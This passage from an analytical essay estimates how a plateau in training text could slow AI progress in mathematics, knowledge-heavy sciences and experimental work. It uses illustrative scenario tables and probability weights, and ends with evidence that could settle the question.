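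That last point is the best argument for leaving the supply of text out of a forecast. The best argument for including it is that the deliberate work has so far succeeded more in some subjects than in others, which a single trend line doesn't show.

### What past trends already include

A forecaster who starts from a recent trend and then adjusts it for data can easily count the same thing twice. For example, if the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 15 points a year, and that is 90 percent faster than before, the earlier rate was about 8 points a year. Suppose reasoning models and reinforcement learning account for all of the difference. A forecast of 15 points a year then already assumes that these methods will keep adding 7. Adding another 7 for "new ways round the data wall" would count them twice and give 22.

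Forecasters subtract too much for the shortage of scientific papers as often as they subtract too little. The largest disclosed training sets hardly grew between spring 2025 and 2026, and developers had used nearly all open-access papers by then. The recent pace of progress therefore already reflects a nearly fixed supply of scientific training text, and subtracting a large penalty for it would count the shortage twice. A forecaster should subtract only for what will get worse, such as general web text running out as well.

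Extrapolating a recent trend can also mislead because new methods often start small. R1-Zero generated at most 1.4 percent as many tokens in reinforcement learning as its base model processed in pretraining. If a developer started there and increased reinforcement learning tenfold a year, reinforcement learning would match pretraining in less than two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the developer's total compute, roughly fourfold a year. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may come from this catching up, which can happen only once. The leading companies don't publish how close their reinforcement learning is to matching pretraining.

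The safest method is to start from the trend in the same subject over the last two years and then ask which of its causes will weaken. A toxicology forecast that starts from the general index is likely to overestimate the pace of progress, even if the forecaster carefully adjusts it for the data limit afterwards.

### From prediction error to test scores

The equations for training on scarce text predict loss, but forecasters want to know what models will be able to do. Amodei told Patel that loss can sometimes be predicted to several significant figures, while it is very hard to predict when a model will learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than a particular day.

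A small drop in a model's error rate can raise its success rate a lot or a little, depending on how many steps a problem has. A model that makes an error in 2 percent of steps will complete a 100-step derivation without error 13 percent of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 37 percent. On a five-step problem, the same improvement raises success only from 90 to 95 percent. A forecaster who knows only the model's loss therefore can't tell whether to expect a large or small gain on a given test.

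The average loss can also hide damage to rare but important tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 in a scientific text carries the decisive step, and a shortage of papers raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, which would be almost invisible next to the 0.026 gain expected from ten times more compute in the earlier example. Amodei gave a similar explanation when Patel asked what could make models plateau. He said that training on the next word might put too much weight on common words and too little on the rare ones that matter in advanced programming, though he didn't expect this.

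For these reasons, 88 percent of the loss reduction does not imply 88 percent of the expected gain on a biology exam. The loss calculations still give a rough idea of how quickly the benefit of pretraining declines.

### Three cases

The following projection estimates the pace of progress once general text stops growing, as a percentage of each subject's own pace in 2024 to 2026. All its inputs are illustrative. The formula is simple:

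Pace = p·P + v·V + O

P is the share of recent progress that came from pretraining on text, V is the share from training on checkable problems, and O is the share from everything else, such as better tools, software and laboratory equipment. The multipliers p and v are the fractions of P and V that continue. Nobody has measured the shares, so the ones below are guesses based on the evidence in earlier sections, particularly that training on checkable problems has helped much more with mathematics and code than with factual recall.

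| Field | Pretraining (P) | Checkable problems (V) | Everything else (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Knowledge-heavy sciences, such as medicine | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Experimental work | 25 | 10 | 65 |

The cases differ in which substitutes keep working:

- **No substitute for new text.** Developers can only train larger models on the same text. By the loss equations, this keeps roughly 45 to 75 percent of the gain from pretraining over the next hundredfold increase in compute. Training on checkable problems adds nothing further.
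- **Repetition and rewriting only.** Developers also make several passes through their text and have models explain it. This keeps 70 to 95 percent of the gain from pretraining, and checkable problems still add nothing.
- **Checkable problems as well.** Pretraining again keeps 70 to 95 percent. Training on checkable problems continues at 70 to 110 percent of its recent contribution, with the low end for a shortage of hard problems and the high end for better methods.

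For example, the low estimate for mathematics with no substitute is 0.45 × 30 + 0 × 50 + 20, or about 34 percent of the recent pace.

| Field | No substitute | Repetition and rewriting only | Checkable problems as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 34–43% | 41–49% | 76–104% |
| Knowledge-heavy sciences | 52–70% | 67–82% | 78–99% |
| Experimental work | 76–84% | 83–89% | 90–100% |

Progress in **mathematics and code** would slow the most if the substitutes failed, because so much of the recent progress in these fields depends on one of them. With no substitute, progress that used to take four years would take 9 to 12. But that substitute has worked best in these fields, and the supply of text has already mattered little for competition problems. A forecaster should therefore give the two slower cases little weight here. The more likely risk is a shortage of problems hard enough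 for the strongest models to learn from.

Forecasts for knowledge-heavy sciences should give much more weight to the case where developers can only repeat and rewrite existing text, because training on checkable problems does little to teach a model rare facts. In that case, four years of progress would take five or six. Retrieval could reduce the slowdown for users who have access to the journals.

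The forecast for **experimental work** changes least because most of that work never depended on text. A small change in the forecast doesn't mean fast progress, since the percentages compare each field with its own past, and AI has been slower to benefit experiments than mathematics. The projection leaves out any new data from automated laboratories.

### Turning the cases into a forecast

A forecaster still has to decide how likely each case is. The weights below are again illustrative, and the last column averages the midpoints of the ranges.

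| Field | No substitute | Repetition and rewriting only | Checkable problems as well | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 5% | 10% | 85% | 83% |
| Knowledge-heavy sciences | 10% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Experimental work | 10% | 45% | 45% | 89% |

At these speeds, four years of progress would take about 4.8 years in mathematics and code, 5 in knowledge-heavy sciences and 4.5 in experimental work. The adjustment applies only after the supply of text stops growing. If that happens at the end of 2028, only two years would be slower in a forecast for the end of 2030. A 20 percent slowdown over those two years would remove less than five months of progress, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most AI forecasts.

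The averages for the first two fields are close, but the risks differ. In mathematics, progress will most likely continue near its recent pace, with a small chance that it slows by more than half. In knowledge-heavy sciences, there is a 50 percent chance of a moderate slowdown, to between 52 and 82 percent of the recent pace. Forecasters should therefore lower the central estimate slightly for both fields and extend the slow end of the range noticeably. Steinhardt similarly gave a 12 percent chance to no significant progress in his 2022 forecast and kept the rest close to the trend.

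The projection depends less on the guesses about shares than on the guesses about probabilities, especially the chance that checkable problems stop helping. Suppose pretraining produced 50 percent of recent progress in mathematics and checkable problems produced 30 percent, instead of the reverse. The range with all the substitutes would only move from 76–104 percent to 76–101 percent. But raising the chance that checkable problems stop helping from 15 to 50 percent, split in the same proportions, would lower the average pace from 83 to 66 percent.

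Several kinds of evidence could settle this within a year or two. The most informative would be separate scores for mathematics and for medical and biological questions that models answer without looking anything up. If both keep rising at their 2025 pace while training sets stay the same size, the case for a slowdown in knowledge-heavy sciences becomes much weaker. If mathematics keeps rising and factual recall levels off, forecasters should give more weight to the scenario with repetition and rewriting only. A new pretraining run several times larger than any before it would also help, especially if its developer disclosed how much of the text was new.
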